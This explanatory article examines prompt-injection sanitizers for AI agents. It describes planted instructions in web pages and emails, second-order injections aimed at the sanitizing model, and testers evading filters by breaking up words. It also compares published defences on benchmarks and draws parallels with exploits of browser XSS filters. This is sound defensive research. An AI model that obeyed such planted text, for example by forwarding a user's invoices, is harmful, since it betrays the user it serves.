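# Can sanitizers that rewrite content for AI agents create new attack surface?

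## Why some defences edit what an AI agent reads

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task for a user in steps, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a folder of files. Much of what it reads comes from strangers, including web pages, incoming mail, reviews and shared documents. Attackers plant instructions in such text, hoping the agent will follow them. Some defences remove whatever looks like an instruction and pass the rest on to the agent. Browser makers once filtered web pages in a similar way, and attackers used some of those filters to attack the pages they were meant to protect. Anyone deciding whether to edit a suspect page, block it, or let it through to an agent that can do little harm needs to know whether the filters now built for agents have the same weakness.

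### From web page to next action

Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation describes how one widely available tool brings a page to a model. The model outputs a request for a web address. Software outside the model then retrieves the full text of the page (extracting it first if the page is a PDF) and adds it to the model's context, the text from which the model computes what it writes next. The model then writes an answer or another tool request. An average web page adds about 2,500 tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text, and a research paper can add 125,000. Anything a tool returns in this way, whether a page, an email or a database record, is called tool output.

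When an agent opens a page, its context already holds the developer's instructions and the user's request. According to *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), current agents generally need the instructions, request and page combined into one input. Instructions the model should follow and text it should only read therefore reach it through the same channel and in the same form.

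SQL injection is a related problem that older software has largely solved. An attacker types database commands into an ordinary web form, and a badly written site runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command separate from the user's data, so the database engine never interprets the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no such separation to enforce, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions over data, or mark the data as data. Both measures help, but the model still has no built-in distinction between instructions and data, and David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection.

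An attack called indirect prompt injection exploits this. A third party plants instructions in content that an agent reads while working for its user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the person typing to the model was the attacker. Greshake and colleagues tested the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read whatever page the user had open, and found that even text on the page that the user could not see influenced the model. An attacker can leave instructions on a public page and wait for a model to retrieve them, or send them by email.

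Attackers now use both routes outside the laboratory. In July 2026 the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). In October another security company, Barracuda, found phishing emails built to manipulate both human readers and AI assistants (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). Developers can't simply wait for models to become immune. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, although some models were far harder to hijack than others.

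### Pass, block or rewrite

If the model cannot reliably ignore a planted instruction, a developer can try to keep the instruction out of the model's context. A guardrail is any layer outside the model that inspects what goes in or out and can act on it. The guardrails discussed here sit between the tool and the model. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) describes its own version, in which the agent writes a tool call, the tool runs, the guardrail processes the result, and only the processed text goes back to the agent. The loop repeats until the task is done. The guardrail therefore handles every page and email the tools return, nearly all of them harmless.

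At that point it can pass a piece of content unchanged, block it, or rewrite it. Commercial toolkits offer much the same options. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*, the guide to its NeMo Guardrails toolkit, describes guardrails that can reject a chunk of retrieved text or alter it, for instance to mask personal data. According to Amazon Web Services' *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, customers can block, mask or just log content, but masking is available only for sensitive information such as names and email addresses.

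A guardrail that judges a whole piece of content and blocks it if it looks malicious is a detector. A guardrail that edits the content and passes on the rest is a sanitizer. The case for sanitizers starts from what a detector throws away. Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026), in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, give the example of a 50-page financial report with a single planted sentence in it: a detector that works correctly discards all 50 pages, and the user gets nothing. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025), in *CommandSans*, add a point about ordinary traffic. Since most tool output is harmless, a detector's false alarms fall mainly on users whom nobody is attacking, and each false alarm stops the agent. When a sanitizer makes the same mistake, it removes some words and the agent carries on. (That is a smaller loss, provided the words were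 not the ones that mattered.)

A fourth option is to leave the text alone and limit what the agent can do after reading it. For example, Anthropic's fetch tool retrieves only URLs that have already appeared in the conversation, either in the user's messages or in certain tool results, so a hijacked model cannot send out the user's private data by putting it in a new URL. Anthropic warns that some risk remains.

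### One email, three outcomes

For example, the owner of a small company has an agent that can read and send email, and asks it to summarise today's message from a furniture supplier. The supplier writes that 40 chairs will arrive on 12 May instead of 5 May and that the invoice is due at the end of the month, and asks the owner to confirm the new date. Somebody who has broken into the supplier's email account has added a sentence instructing the agent to forward the company's other invoices to an outside address.

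| The guardrail's act | What the agent receives | What the owner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The whole email, including the planted sentence | A correct summary if the model ignores the sentence. If the model follows it, the summary may look just as good, but the attacker has the invoices |
| Block | A notice in place of the email, or nothing, because the run stops | No leak, but no summary either, and no word of the new delivery date |
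| Rewrite | The email without the planted sentence | A correct summary and no leak |

The result in the last row is the reason to build a sanitizer, and it is clearly the best one for this email. Its small drawback is that, unless the guardrail reports what it cut, the owner does not learn that someone has broken into the supplier's mail account. A notice of a blocked email might at least have hinted at the break-in.

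The email also contains a legitimate instruction, the request to confirm the date. When Das and colleagues prepare training data for their sanitizer, they label sentences that tell an AI system to do something and leave unlabelled those that ask the same of a person. The row assumes that the sanitizer makes this distinction correctly.

### Two ways for a sanitizer to fail

An attack surface is the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter the system, affect it or extract data, which is close to the wording of NIST's glossary entry *attack surface*. A sanitizer adds another such point because it reads text that attackers write and its output shapes what the agent does. Any filter does the same, so this alone is not an argument against sanitizers. The important question is what attackers can do through a sanitizer that they couldn't do before.

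Suppose the attacker rephrases the planted sentence, the sanitizer fails to recognise it, and the agent forwards the invoices. A bypass is an attack like this one, which the sanitizer fails to remove and which still works on the agent that reads the sanitizer's output. The owner would have lost the invoices without a sanitizer too. David C expects attackers to bypass any filter that works from a list of known bad phrases, because they can word the same request in endless ways.

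Now suppose there is no attacker, and the sanitizer mistakes the sentence about the delivery for an instruction and deletes it. The agent's summary leaves out the change of date, and the owner sends someone to wait for chairs on 5 May. The summary would have been right without the sanitizer. This is a sanitizer-made fault, a harm that exists only because the sanitizer changed the content or was there to be attacked. The term also covers such harms when an attacker causes them on purpose.

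One can tell a bypass from a harm the sanitizer caused by imagining the same email and the same agent with the sanitizer switched off. If the harm disappears, the sanitizer caused it; otherwise, the attack bypassed it. A sanitizer that attackers bypass half the time may still be worth having, because it stops the other half of attacks. But harms the sanitizer causes count against it, and enough of them would leave users worse off than with no sanitizer.

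A sanitizer can also give an owner false confidence. If the owner lets the agent send mail unsupervised because a sanitizer is in place, a bypass does more harm than the same attack would have done to a more cautious owner with no sanitizer. That extra harm comes from the owner's decision about the filter, not from the filter's changes to the text, so it still belongs with bypasses. The harm is real, though, and David C tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

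### Counting attacks and finished tasks

Researchers evaluate guardrails using two measures, attack success rate and utility. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes correctly, measured both with and without an attack.

A tester might give an agent ten user tasks. With no attack, the agent completes eight, so its utility is 80%. The tester then pairs each task with four attacker goals, making 40 cases. In 12 cases the agent does what the attacker wants, an attack success rate of 30%. In 24 it completes the user's task with no harmful side effect, so its utility under attack is 60%. In the other four it does neither. If a guardrail then blocks every tool output, the attack success rate drops to zero, but utility drops to almost nothing because the agent can no longer read anything.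 An attack success rate is therefore of little use without a utility figure.

Many of the published results come from AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It simulates four settings: an office workspace with email, calendar and files; the messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. The first version has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments, and 27 attacker's goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Within each setting, every task meets every goal:

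$$40 \times 6 + 21 \times 5 + 20 \times 7 + 16 \times 9 = 629$$

In each of the 629 security cases, the planted text sits where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as in the body of an email or on a web page. After each run, ordinary program code checks the simulated world to see whether the attack succeeded, for example by moving money or sending an email. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this over using a second language model as a judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

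Under this scoring, a bypass that achieves one of the listed goals raises the attack success rate, but faults caused by the sanitizer are not counted separately. If the sanitizer deletes the delivery date from the supplier's email, the test records at most one more unfinished user task, which looks the same as a task the agent failed on its own. Even if an attacker wanted the date deleted, the deletion would not raise the attack success rate unless someone had written that goal into the test.

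The benchmark has changed since 2024. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect* (2025) added workspace goals that involve stealing data in bulk, and the original project adopted them. The workspace now has 14 goals instead of six, according to Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a page in the UK AI Security Institute's public collection of AI tests. The same calculation now gives 949 cases, the number that Bhagwatkar and colleagues use. Researchers still rely on the benchmark, which *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes as offering over 900 combinations.

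AgentDojo's attack success rates need careful reading, mainly because they depend on how hard the attacker tries. When NIST first tested Anthropic's October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest of AgentDojo's standard attacks worked 11% of the time. Testers then wrote new attacks for that model, and the rate rose to 81%. Repeated attempts also helped, raising the average success rate across five attacker goals from 57% on a single attempt to 80% over 25. Bhagwatkar and colleagues consider weak attacks the most important flaw in current benchmarks, including AgentDojo. A sanitizer that stops nearly all the standard attacks may still fail against stronger ones.

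Attack success rates also vary widely around the average. When Debenedetti and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with no added defence, attacks succeeded in 92% of the Slack cases, perhaps because outsiders control so much of what the agent reads there. Attacks never succeeded at one travel goal, which required two unrelated malicious acts.

Figures from different papers are also hard to compare. For GPT-4o with no defence, under nominally the same standard attack, Inspect Evals measured an attack success rate of 31%, Das and colleagues 35%, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues 58%, while the benchmark's public leaderboard lists 48%. Different versions of the tasks probably account for some of the gap. A drop from 35% to 3% in one paper and a drop from 58% to zero in another therefore do not show which sanitizer is better. It is safer to compare a defence with the undefended agent in the same paper.

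## How agent sanitizers find and remove instructions

To clean the supplier's email, a sanitizer has to find the planted sentence and then produce a version of the email without it. Published designs differ on both steps. For the second step, some only delete text, so the agent reads the original with parts missing. Others have a language model write a new copy, which may contain words that were not in the original email.

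### Tagging every instruction to an AI

CommandSans, the sanitizer that Das and colleagues built, uses a small model to label each token of a tool output as part of an instruction to an AI system or not. Software then deletes the tokens labelled as instructions. The model receives only the tool output, without the user's request.

Das and colleagues' sanitizer removes all instructions to AI systems, malicious or not, following an old rule of computer security that data should contain no executable instructions. Most filters look for malicious instructions, but whether an instruction is malicious depends on context. A note asking an email assistant to forward invoices to an outside address could come from a thief, or from an owner who employs an outside accountant. It is much easier to tell from the note alone that it addresses an AI. An owner who keeps a file of standing instructions for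 the agent would presumably lose those too, if the agent reads the file through a tool whose output is sanitized.

This label also makes training data easy to find. Realistic injections are scarce, but the datasets developers use to teach models to follow instructions are full of instructions to AI systems. Das and colleagues took 2,000 samples from each of two such datasets and had GPT-4 mark every passage addressed to an AI. They checked 100 samples from each labelling run by hand and found wrong labels in fewer than 5%. They trained the plain version of CommandSans on these 4,000 samples, none of which were malicious. The extended version's training data also included about 5,400 synthetic tool outputs with injections inserted, and text with random characters and HTML tags scattered through it. They added the random characters because human testers had got past the plain version by breaking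 up words.

The model is a version of XLM-RoBERTa with 279 million parameters, which is small by current standards. An appendix table, however, lists the plain version as using a larger model. Das and colleagues chose it because it is an encoder, which labels each token and cannot write text or carry out instructions. When they gave GPT-4 the same labelling job, a second-order injection (one aimed at the sanitizing model) made it leave the real injection unmarked.

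On AgentDojo, they used a standard attack that poses as an important message from the user:

| Agent's model | Attack success: no defence, plain, extended | Utility without attack: no defence, plain, extended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.67%, 5.80%, 3.48% | 69.07%, 74.23%, 77.32% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.95%, 1.16%, 0.74% | 88.66%, 84.54%, 84.54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.02%, 2.53%, 0.84% | 79.38%, 68.04%, 74.23% |

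The extended version cut attack success by a factor of seven to nineteen. Das and colleagues see no significant loss of utility, which is roughly fair. With the extended version, the agent completed four fewer of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks on Claude, five fewer on Gemini and eight more on GPT-4o. Deleting words from harmless emails should not help an agent, so the gain on GPT-4o probably reflects variation between runs, and the losses on Claude and Gemini are smaller than that gain. The plain version's loss of eleven tasks on Gemini is harder to attribute to such variation.

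Das and colleagues also trained a comparable model to find malicious injections instead of all instructions to AI. It did much worse, cutting attack success only to 21.92% on GPT-4o and 13.91% on Gemini, and leaving it unchanged on Claude. The two models were trained on different samples as well as different labels, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. Still, the plain version of CommandSans, whose training data contained no attacks, did better with all three agents than the model trained on attacks.

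Results on other benchmarks are more mixed. BIPIA plants instructions in emails, tables, news and answers about code. With GPT-4o as the model behind the filter, the plain version cut attack success from 57.1% to 13.8%, but the extended version cut it only to 26.5%, so the extra training that helped on AgentDojo hurt here. Neither version made much difference on the code questions, where attack success stayed between 33% and 36%. The sanitizer looks for instructions rather than other harmful content, and Das and colleagues found that in these cases it had removed the instructions but left the malicious code that came with them.

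Another benchmark, SEP, hides a stray instruction in a piece of data and checks whether a model carries it out. The extended version of the sanitizer cut the success rate from 68.25% to 5.65%, and 82% of the cleaned texts matched the original data exactly. The other 18% had either lost some of the original words or kept part of the injection.

### Writing out a clean copy

AgentDojo includes an email that lists someone's to-dos for the week, all written as imperatives, so a filter that deletes imperatives would remove the whole list. CommandSans avoids this by checking whom a sentence addresses. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead checks whether the sentence is relevant to the user's task.

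Their filter is a fine-tuned copy of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta with eight billion parameters. It receives the user's request and the tool output, then rewrites the output without any injected or irrelevant instructions. The request proved essential. An early version without it stopped every AgentDojo attack by discarding everything that looked like an instruction, but this also removed harmless text the agent needed and reduced utility.

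Wang and colleagues made their training examples from about 19,000 ordinary text tasks. They took a task with its accompanying text, inserted an instruction from some other task, and trained the model to reproduce the text as it stood before the insertion. If $u$ is the user's request, $x$ the text with the injection and $x_{\text{clean}}$ the text without it, training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

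$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(x_{\text{clean}} \mid u, x)$$

which makes the correct copy as probable as possible. The injections came at the start of the text in 20% of cases, at the end in another 20%, and at a random point in the rest. The training set also contained every text without an injection, so that the model would learn to copy harmless text unchanged.

Training makes a faithful copy likely but cannot guarantee one. In early experiments, the model sometimes deleted an injection and then added its own text, so Wang and colleagues added training examples in which the source text ends abruptly and the correct copy does too. Rewriting also sometimes produced invalid JSON, a format programs use to exchange records made of labelled fields. DataFilter therefore splits each record up, filters the labels and values one at a time, and reassembles the record with ordinary code.

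On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, DataFilter cut the success rate of the attack posing as an important message from 42.2% to 0.2%. With DataFilter, the highest success rate across four standard attacks was 1.2%. Utility without an attack fell from 81.4% to 79.4%, a difference of about two tasks. Wang and colleagues estimate that DataFilter adds less than a twentieth of a cent and about half a second per task.

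Bhagwatkar and colleagues get a similar effect without training. Their tool-output firewall, the Sanitizer, is a general-purpose language model with a prompt. The model receives the user's task and the tool output, with instructions to remove any injection that would have the agent do something unrelated to the task, while keeping the format and leaving personal information alone. It returns a short explanation, a verdict on whether the original was safe, and the cleaned text, which is the only part that goes to the agent.

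With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the Sanitizer cut attack success from 57.69% to zero. Without an attack, the undefended agent completed 83% of tasks. The agent with the Sanitizer completed 74% according to the main results, but 68% according to an appendix table for what seems to be the same test. Either way, the loss is well above DataFilter's two points. On τ-bench, which tests agents on conversations with simulated users, the Sanitizer cut attack success from 56% to zero, and utility without an attack rose from 52% to 59%. It also worked with a much smaller model, the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3, reducing attack success from 18.7% to 0.8% on a corrected version of AgentDojo. Because the method writes everything out twice, the defended system with GPT-4o produced 2.67 times as many output tokens as the undefended one.

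Bhagwatkar and colleagues pair the Sanitizer with a second filter, the Minimizer, which edits what the agent sends to a tool and removes private data the tool doesn't need. On its own, the Minimizer cut attack success only to 18%. The Sanitizer alone had already cut it to zero, so adding the Minimizer couldn't reduce it further, and doing so lowered utility without an attack to 58%.

A language model can also find an injection without rewriting anything. In PromptArmor, the model only quotes the injected passage, and ordinary code deletes the closest match from the tool output. The agent therefore reads only text that was in the original. Wang and colleagues built their own version with GPT-4.1 because no code was available. On AgentDojo, its highest attack success rate was 2.5%. Utility without an attack fell from 81.4% to 72.2%, partly because the method sometimes removed harmless content.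 They had to change the original prompt because the model kept adding remarks about the injection's location, which interfered with the matching. These figures come from a competitor's reconstruction, and the original may do better.

### Following the instruction to find it

The designs described so far all train or ask a model to recognise injections. *PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead tells a spare model to follow any instructions in the text, then checks which words most influenced its response.

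To do this they read the model's attention weights. When a language model computes its next token, it draws on the earlier tokens to different degrees, and the attention weights record how much it draws on each. The calculation takes place many times in parallel, in units called heads, which are arranged in layers. PISanitizer uses the weights as follows:

1. It gives Llama 3.1 8B the text with a prompt to do anything the text says, and has the model produce a single token. This model has no tools, so following an injection does no harm.
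2. For each token $k$ of the text, it averages the attention weights $a_k^{l,h}$ from the new token over the $H$ heads $h$ of a layer $l$, and keeps the highest average found in any layer:

$$s_k = \max_{l} \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a_k^{l,h}$$

3. It smooths these scores along the text, looks for peaks, and joins peaks that lie close together, because an injected instruction is usually a run of neighbouring tokens.
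4. If the highest group of peaks exceeds a fixed threshold, it deletes that group and starts again, up to five times.

Taking the maximum over layers in step 2 keeps uninformative layers from diluting the signal. On one question-answering dataset, averaging over everything instead lowered the no-attack score from 0.59 to 0.55.

Geng and colleagues argue that the more forcefully an injection makes models follow it, the more attention it should draw in the first step, and the more likely PISanitizer is to delete it. To evade PISanitizer, an attacker would need text that works on the agent's model when that model has the user's request, but draws little attention from the spare model, which is prompted to follow everything.

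Unlike DataFilter, PISanitizer must not use the user's request. When Geng and colleagues replaced their own prompt with the request, the spare model attended to the words that held the answer. PISanitizer then deleted those words, and the score without an attack dropped from 0.59 to 0.42.

PISanitizer was tested on long documents, mostly between 4,000 and 20,000 tokens, with tasks such as summarising government reports and completing code. Across seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5, a strong standard attack succeeded in between 0% and 100% of undefended cases, depending on the model and the task. With PISanitizer, it succeeded in at most 2%. GPT-5 resisted most of these attacks without PISanitizer, except in code completion, where PISanitizer reduced the attack's success rate from 68% to zero. On clean documents, PISanitizer deleted less than one token on average and left task scores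 unchanged. When there was an injection, about a fifth of the tokens it deleted were harmless, and about a tenth of the injected tokens remained, though these were evidently too broken to work.

DataFilter did badly in the same experiments. When asked which of 30 passages matched a summary, the undefended model was always right on clean text, but with DataFilter it was right only a third of the time. On some of the other tasks, attacks still succeeded in up to 30% of cases. A rival team ran the experiments, and Wang and colleagues had trained DataFilter on short texts, but the weakness still matters because agents read long documents.

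PISanitizer's only test with tool calls used InjecAgent, a set of simulated tool outputs containing attacks, where the sanitizer cut attack success from 37% to 2%. InjecAgent doesn't measure utility, so the test doesn't show whether the agent could still do its job.

### Cutting out sentences that don't fit

SONAR, designed by Datta and colleagues, deletes whole sentences. It uses natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and estimates the probability that the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Like the encoder in CommandSans, the model outputs only scores, so an attacker can't get it to carry out an injection.

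SONAR compares each sentence of the tool output with the user's instruction. If $p_e(u,v)$ is the probability that $u$ implies $v$, and $p_c(u,v)$ the probability that $u$ contradicts $v$, then a sentence $S_i$ gets two scores against the instruction $I$:

$$a_i = p_e(I, S_i) - p_c(I, S_i), \qquad c_i = p_c(S_i, I)$$

The first score measures how well the instruction supports the sentence, and the second measures how strongly the sentence contradicts the instruction. A factual sentence in a report scores near zero on both, because an instruction to summarise a document neither implies nor rules out any particular fact. A command to drop the task and do something else should score low on the first and high on the second.

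SONAR then converts both scores into z-scores, the number of standard deviations by which a value differs from the average for the same text, and combines them:

$$q_i = z(c_i) + z(-a_i)$$

It flags every sentence whose $q_i$ is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Datta and colleagues use a relative threshold because scores vary widely between kinds of text. In a technical manual where most sentences have a contradiction score of about 0.02, an injection at 0.20 would fall below a fixed threshold of 0.50 but still stand out from its neighbours. A second check flags sentences that read like commands, to catch injections that don't contradict the user's request, such as one asking for all answers in German during a translation task.

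An injection often spans several sentences, some of which look innocent by themselves, so SONAR deletes flagged sentences along with any neighbours that fit the instruction badly or are closely related in meaning to a flagged sentence. It also removes any harmless sentence between the deleted ones, on the grounds that a fragmented text would be worse.

With a relative threshold, some sentence always stands out, even in a clean text. If no sentence crosses the threshold, SONAR flags the most suspicious one anyway, so it can delete a sentence from an email that nobody has tampered with. Datta and colleagues report that losing one sentence from a longer text has a negligible effect on performance. That is plausible for a summary of a long report, but in a five-sentence email from a furniture supplier, the deleted sentence might be the one that gives the new delivery date.

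The researchers tested SONAR on three benchmarks, including BIPIA, with five open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They report that it cut attack success to nearly zero and did significantly better than nine other defences. The benchmarks use text tasks such as answering questions about an email, so the results are weak evidence of how well SONAR would protect agents that make a series of tool calls.

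### Keeping only what the task needs

All the designs above keep the text by default and look for parts to remove. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) instead proposes keeping only the data the agent needs. For example, an agent sending an email needs one address, but the tool it calls may return a whole contact record, with a phone number, a description and a comments field where an attacker could write anything. The method passes on the address and drops the rest.

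When the agent calls a tool, the method has the language model specify what data the tool should return, their format, and the limits on their values. An age, for example, should be a number between 0 and 120. The model then extracts only the data that meet this description. An injected instruction is rarely a valid date or email address, so the model usually leaves it out. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a false address in the right format would still get through.

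Extraction doesn't help when the user wants a summary of an email, because the agent needs the whole text. For such cases, Yu and colleagues add a second module that shows the tool output to the model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool in response. If it does, the module prompts the model to remove whatever triggered the call. This module is similar to PISanitizer, but it checks for attempted tool calls instead of measuring attention.

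With both modules on AgentDojo, extraction first, the attack posing as an important message almost never worked. The cost was far higher than for any other design here:

| Agent's model | Attack success: no defence, defended | Tasks completed without attack, out of 97: no defence, defended |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.45%, 0.53% | 60, 47 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.23%, 0.00% | 48, 28 |
| Qwen3 32B | 29.82%, 0.11% | 81, 44 |

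Much of the damage on Qwen3 came from the second module, which often mistook ordinary data for something that triggers tool calls and deleted it. With extraction alone, the agent completed 62 tasks, or 70 if the extracting model also saw the whole conversation so far. Attack success then averaged under 1%, although including a run with no attack lowers that average.

Oddly, utility was often higher with an attack than without one. For Qwen3 with the two modules in reverse order, it was 49% under attack and 37% otherwise. Yu and colleagues suggest that the extra processing causes mistakes when there is nothing to remove. AgentDojo's mix of tasks may also contribute. Office tasks make up 40 of the 97 user tasks but 560 of the 949 cases under attack, because each is paired with more attacker goals than tasks in the other settings are. A defence that does well on office tasks would score higher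 under attack for that reason alone.

### What remains for fixed rules

Web software has long sanitized input with fixed rules that remove or encode a set of dangerous characters. Geng and colleagues took the idea for PISanitizer from this practice, but they note that ordinary language has no such clear boundary between instructions and data, so a sanitizer for language models has to work from meaning. Yu and colleagues object to pattern matching because it catches only injections that somebody has already seen.

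Model-based sanitizers still use ordinary rule-based code for some steps. Code takes apart and rebuilds the JSON records in DataFilter, and it makes the deletions in CommandSans and PromptArmor. When code makes the edit, a model's mistake can remove the wrong words but cannot add new ones. Commercial guardrails may not edit out instructions at all. Amazon's Bedrock masks only sensitive information, so a customer who wants to keep a detected injection from the agent has to block the content.

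All the results below come from standard attacks that were not tailored to the sanitizer being tested. Each change is meaningful only relative to its own baseline.

| Method | Unit edited | Can the output contain text absent from the input? | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommandSans, extended version, by Das and colleagues | Token | No, it only deletes | AgentDojo attack success from 34.67% to 3.48% (GPT-4o), 4.95% to 0.74% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 16.02% to 0.84% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
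| DataFilter, by Wang and colleagues | Whole text, or each field of a JSON record | Yes, a model writes the copy | AgentDojo attack success from 42.2% to 0.2% (GPT-4o) |
| Tool-output Sanitizer, by Bhagwatkar and colleagues | Whole tool output | Yes, a model writes the copy | AgentDojo attack success from 57.69% to 0% (GPT-4o) |
| PISanitizer, by Geng and colleagues | Run of neighbouring tokens | No, it only deletes | At most 2% attack success on long documents (seven models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5) |
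| SONAR, by Datta and colleagues | Sentence | No, it only deletes | Nearly zero attack success on three text benchmarks (five Llama, Mistral and Qwen models) |
| Tool Result Parsing, both modules, by Yu and colleagues | Data field, or passage in a longer text | Yes, a model writes out the extracted data | AgentDojo attack success from 22–30% to at most 0.53% (gpt-oss-120b, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B) |

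## How browser XSS filters made safe pages vulnerable

Browser developers had to choose between editing and blocking long before developers of AI agents did. In 2008 Microsoft gave Internet Explorer 8 a filter that edited suspicious web pages before the browser displayed them, and in 2010 Google built a filter with the same purpose into Chrome. Both filters stopped some attacks but also made new attacks possible on pages that would otherwise have been safe. Microsoft removed its filter from Edge, the successor to Internet Explorer, in 2018, and Google removed Chrome's a year later.

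### How an attack travels in a link

A web page can contain scripts, small programs that the visitor's browser runs. A script on a webmail page can read the visitor's mail and send messages, but browsers normally prevent scripts from other sites from doing so. In cross-site scripting, or XSS, an attacker gets around this restriction by having the trusted site deliver the attacker's script, which then runs with the site's privileges.

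In reflected XSS, the script arrives in a link. Many sites repeat part of a visitor's request on the page they send back. For example, a shop may print the search term above the results. The attacker writes a link to the shop with a script as the search term, and persuades someone to click it. The victim's browser then sends the script to the shop. If the shop's server copies the search term into the results page without encoding it as plain text, the browser runs the script.

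Proper encoding prevents this, and each flaw is easy to fix, but a large site can have many. *Regular Expressions Considered Harmful in Client-Side XSS Filters* (Bates, Barth and Jackson, 2010) makes the case for browser filters by pointing out that many sites never fix all their flaws. A browser can help because it handles both the request and the response. If the same script appears in both, the server has probably reflected it.

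This comparison cannot detect stored XSS, in which the attacker has already saved the script on the site's server, perhaps in a comment. The victim's request doesn't contain the script, so the filter has nothing to match against the page.

### How Internet Explorer 8 edited pages

The Microsoft engineer David Ross created the first filter of this kind to come with a major browser, and described its workings in August 2008 in Microsoft's *IE 8 XSS Filter Architecture / Implementation*. It had four steps:

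1. When a visitor went from one site to another, the filter scanned the address and any submitted form data for text resembling a known kind of attack, such as a tag that loads a script.
2. It built a search pattern from each match. Servers often drop or change punctuation when they copy text, so the pattern for a script tag kept only letters, digits and the angle brackets. In place of any other character, it accepted a run of up to ten arbitrary characters.
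3. It searched the page that came back for this pattern.
4. Where the pattern matched, it replaced a preselected character with a hash sign. Changing one letter in the name of a script tag, for example, stops the browser from recognising the tag. The visitor saw the rest of the page, with a notice that the browser had modified it.

Microsoft called this replacement "neutering". Ross considered blocking whole pages unacceptable. In *IE8 Security Part IV*, the July announcement of the filter, he expected people to turn it off if it "broke the web". His colleague Eric Lawrence added in the comments that editing also let the filter match more aggressively, since a page would usually still work after a false match. Das and colleagues now make a similar argument for CommandSans. One reader of the IE8 post was unconvinced, and wrote that every rewriting filter they knew of had at least one flaw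 that opened new routes of attack.

Ross knew of the danger, and the announcement says that filtering "must not introduce new attack scenarios that would not otherwise exist". It gives the example of an attacker who makes the filter damage the tag that closes a script. The browser might then treat the text after that tag as more script, including text written by strangers. The August description adds that neutering quotation marks would be a mistake, because an attacker could use the filter to remove a quotation mark that kept a page safe.

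Microsoft also asked Amit Klein of the security company Trusteer to review the design. In *Ruminations on Microsoft's IE8 XSS Filter*, published in September 2008, Klein expected the filter to make reflected XSS far harder to exploit, because an attacker would need a flaw in the site that matched a gap in the filter. But he was uneasy that a malicious site could display another site inside a frame, a window within the page, and choose the address so that the filter disabled some of the framed site's scripts. Ross replied that attackers could already disable scripts in a frame with an existing browser setting. However, that setting applied to the whole frame, whereas the filter let an attacker pick individual scripts.

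### XSS on sites with no flaw of their own

The harm Ross had wanted to rule out became public in November 2009. *CVE-2009-4074 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), states that attackers could use the filter's "response-changing mechanism" to carry out XSS attacks on sites with "no inherent XSS vulnerabilities".

Such an attack targets a site that correctly encodes untrusted text, so the browser displays it without running it. The attacker sends the victim to the page through a link containing text that resembles some of the page's own markup. The filter detects the resemblance and changes a character in that markup. The browser then parses the page differently and runs some of the untrusted text as script. The same link would do nothing with the filter switched off, so the filter creates this vulnerability, rather than failing to block an existing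 one.

David Lindsay and Eduardo Vela Nava, who reported the problem to Microsoft, presented it at the Black Hat Europe conference in April 2010. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers reveal Internet Explorer 8 XSS filtering flaw* lists Google, Wikipedia, Twitter and Microsoft's own Bing among the affected sites. Lindsay told Dark Reading, in *IE 8 Security Features Could Be Turned Against Users, Researchers Say*, that it was ironic to use a security filter to attack sites that "take security seriously".

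In *Guidance on Internet Explorer XSS Filter* (Ross, 2010), Microsoft confirmed that the fault existed on high-profile sites, and listed updates in January and March 2010 and another due in June. The June update would address a related fault involving script tags, for which real examples had been "hard to come by". Ross still advised people to use a browser with an XSS filter, because in most cases its benefits outweighed the risks.

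The updates did not stop all attacks of this type. Masato Kinugawa reported others in which the filter replaced a dot in a page with a hash sign, and in December 2015 Microsoft changed the filter to insert a caret instead. *Abusing XSS Filter* (Kinugawa, 2016) explains that a hash sign in that position makes a script invalid, so the browser won't run it. A caret is a valid JavaScript operator, so the altered script still runs but does something else. Kinugawa found a documentation page on Google's cloud site where a single caret defeated a safety check and let an attacker's script run, and Google paid a reward of $3,133.70. In June 2016, Microsoft changed the filter again to block the whole page whenever it would have replaced a dot.

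### Making the filter attack the page

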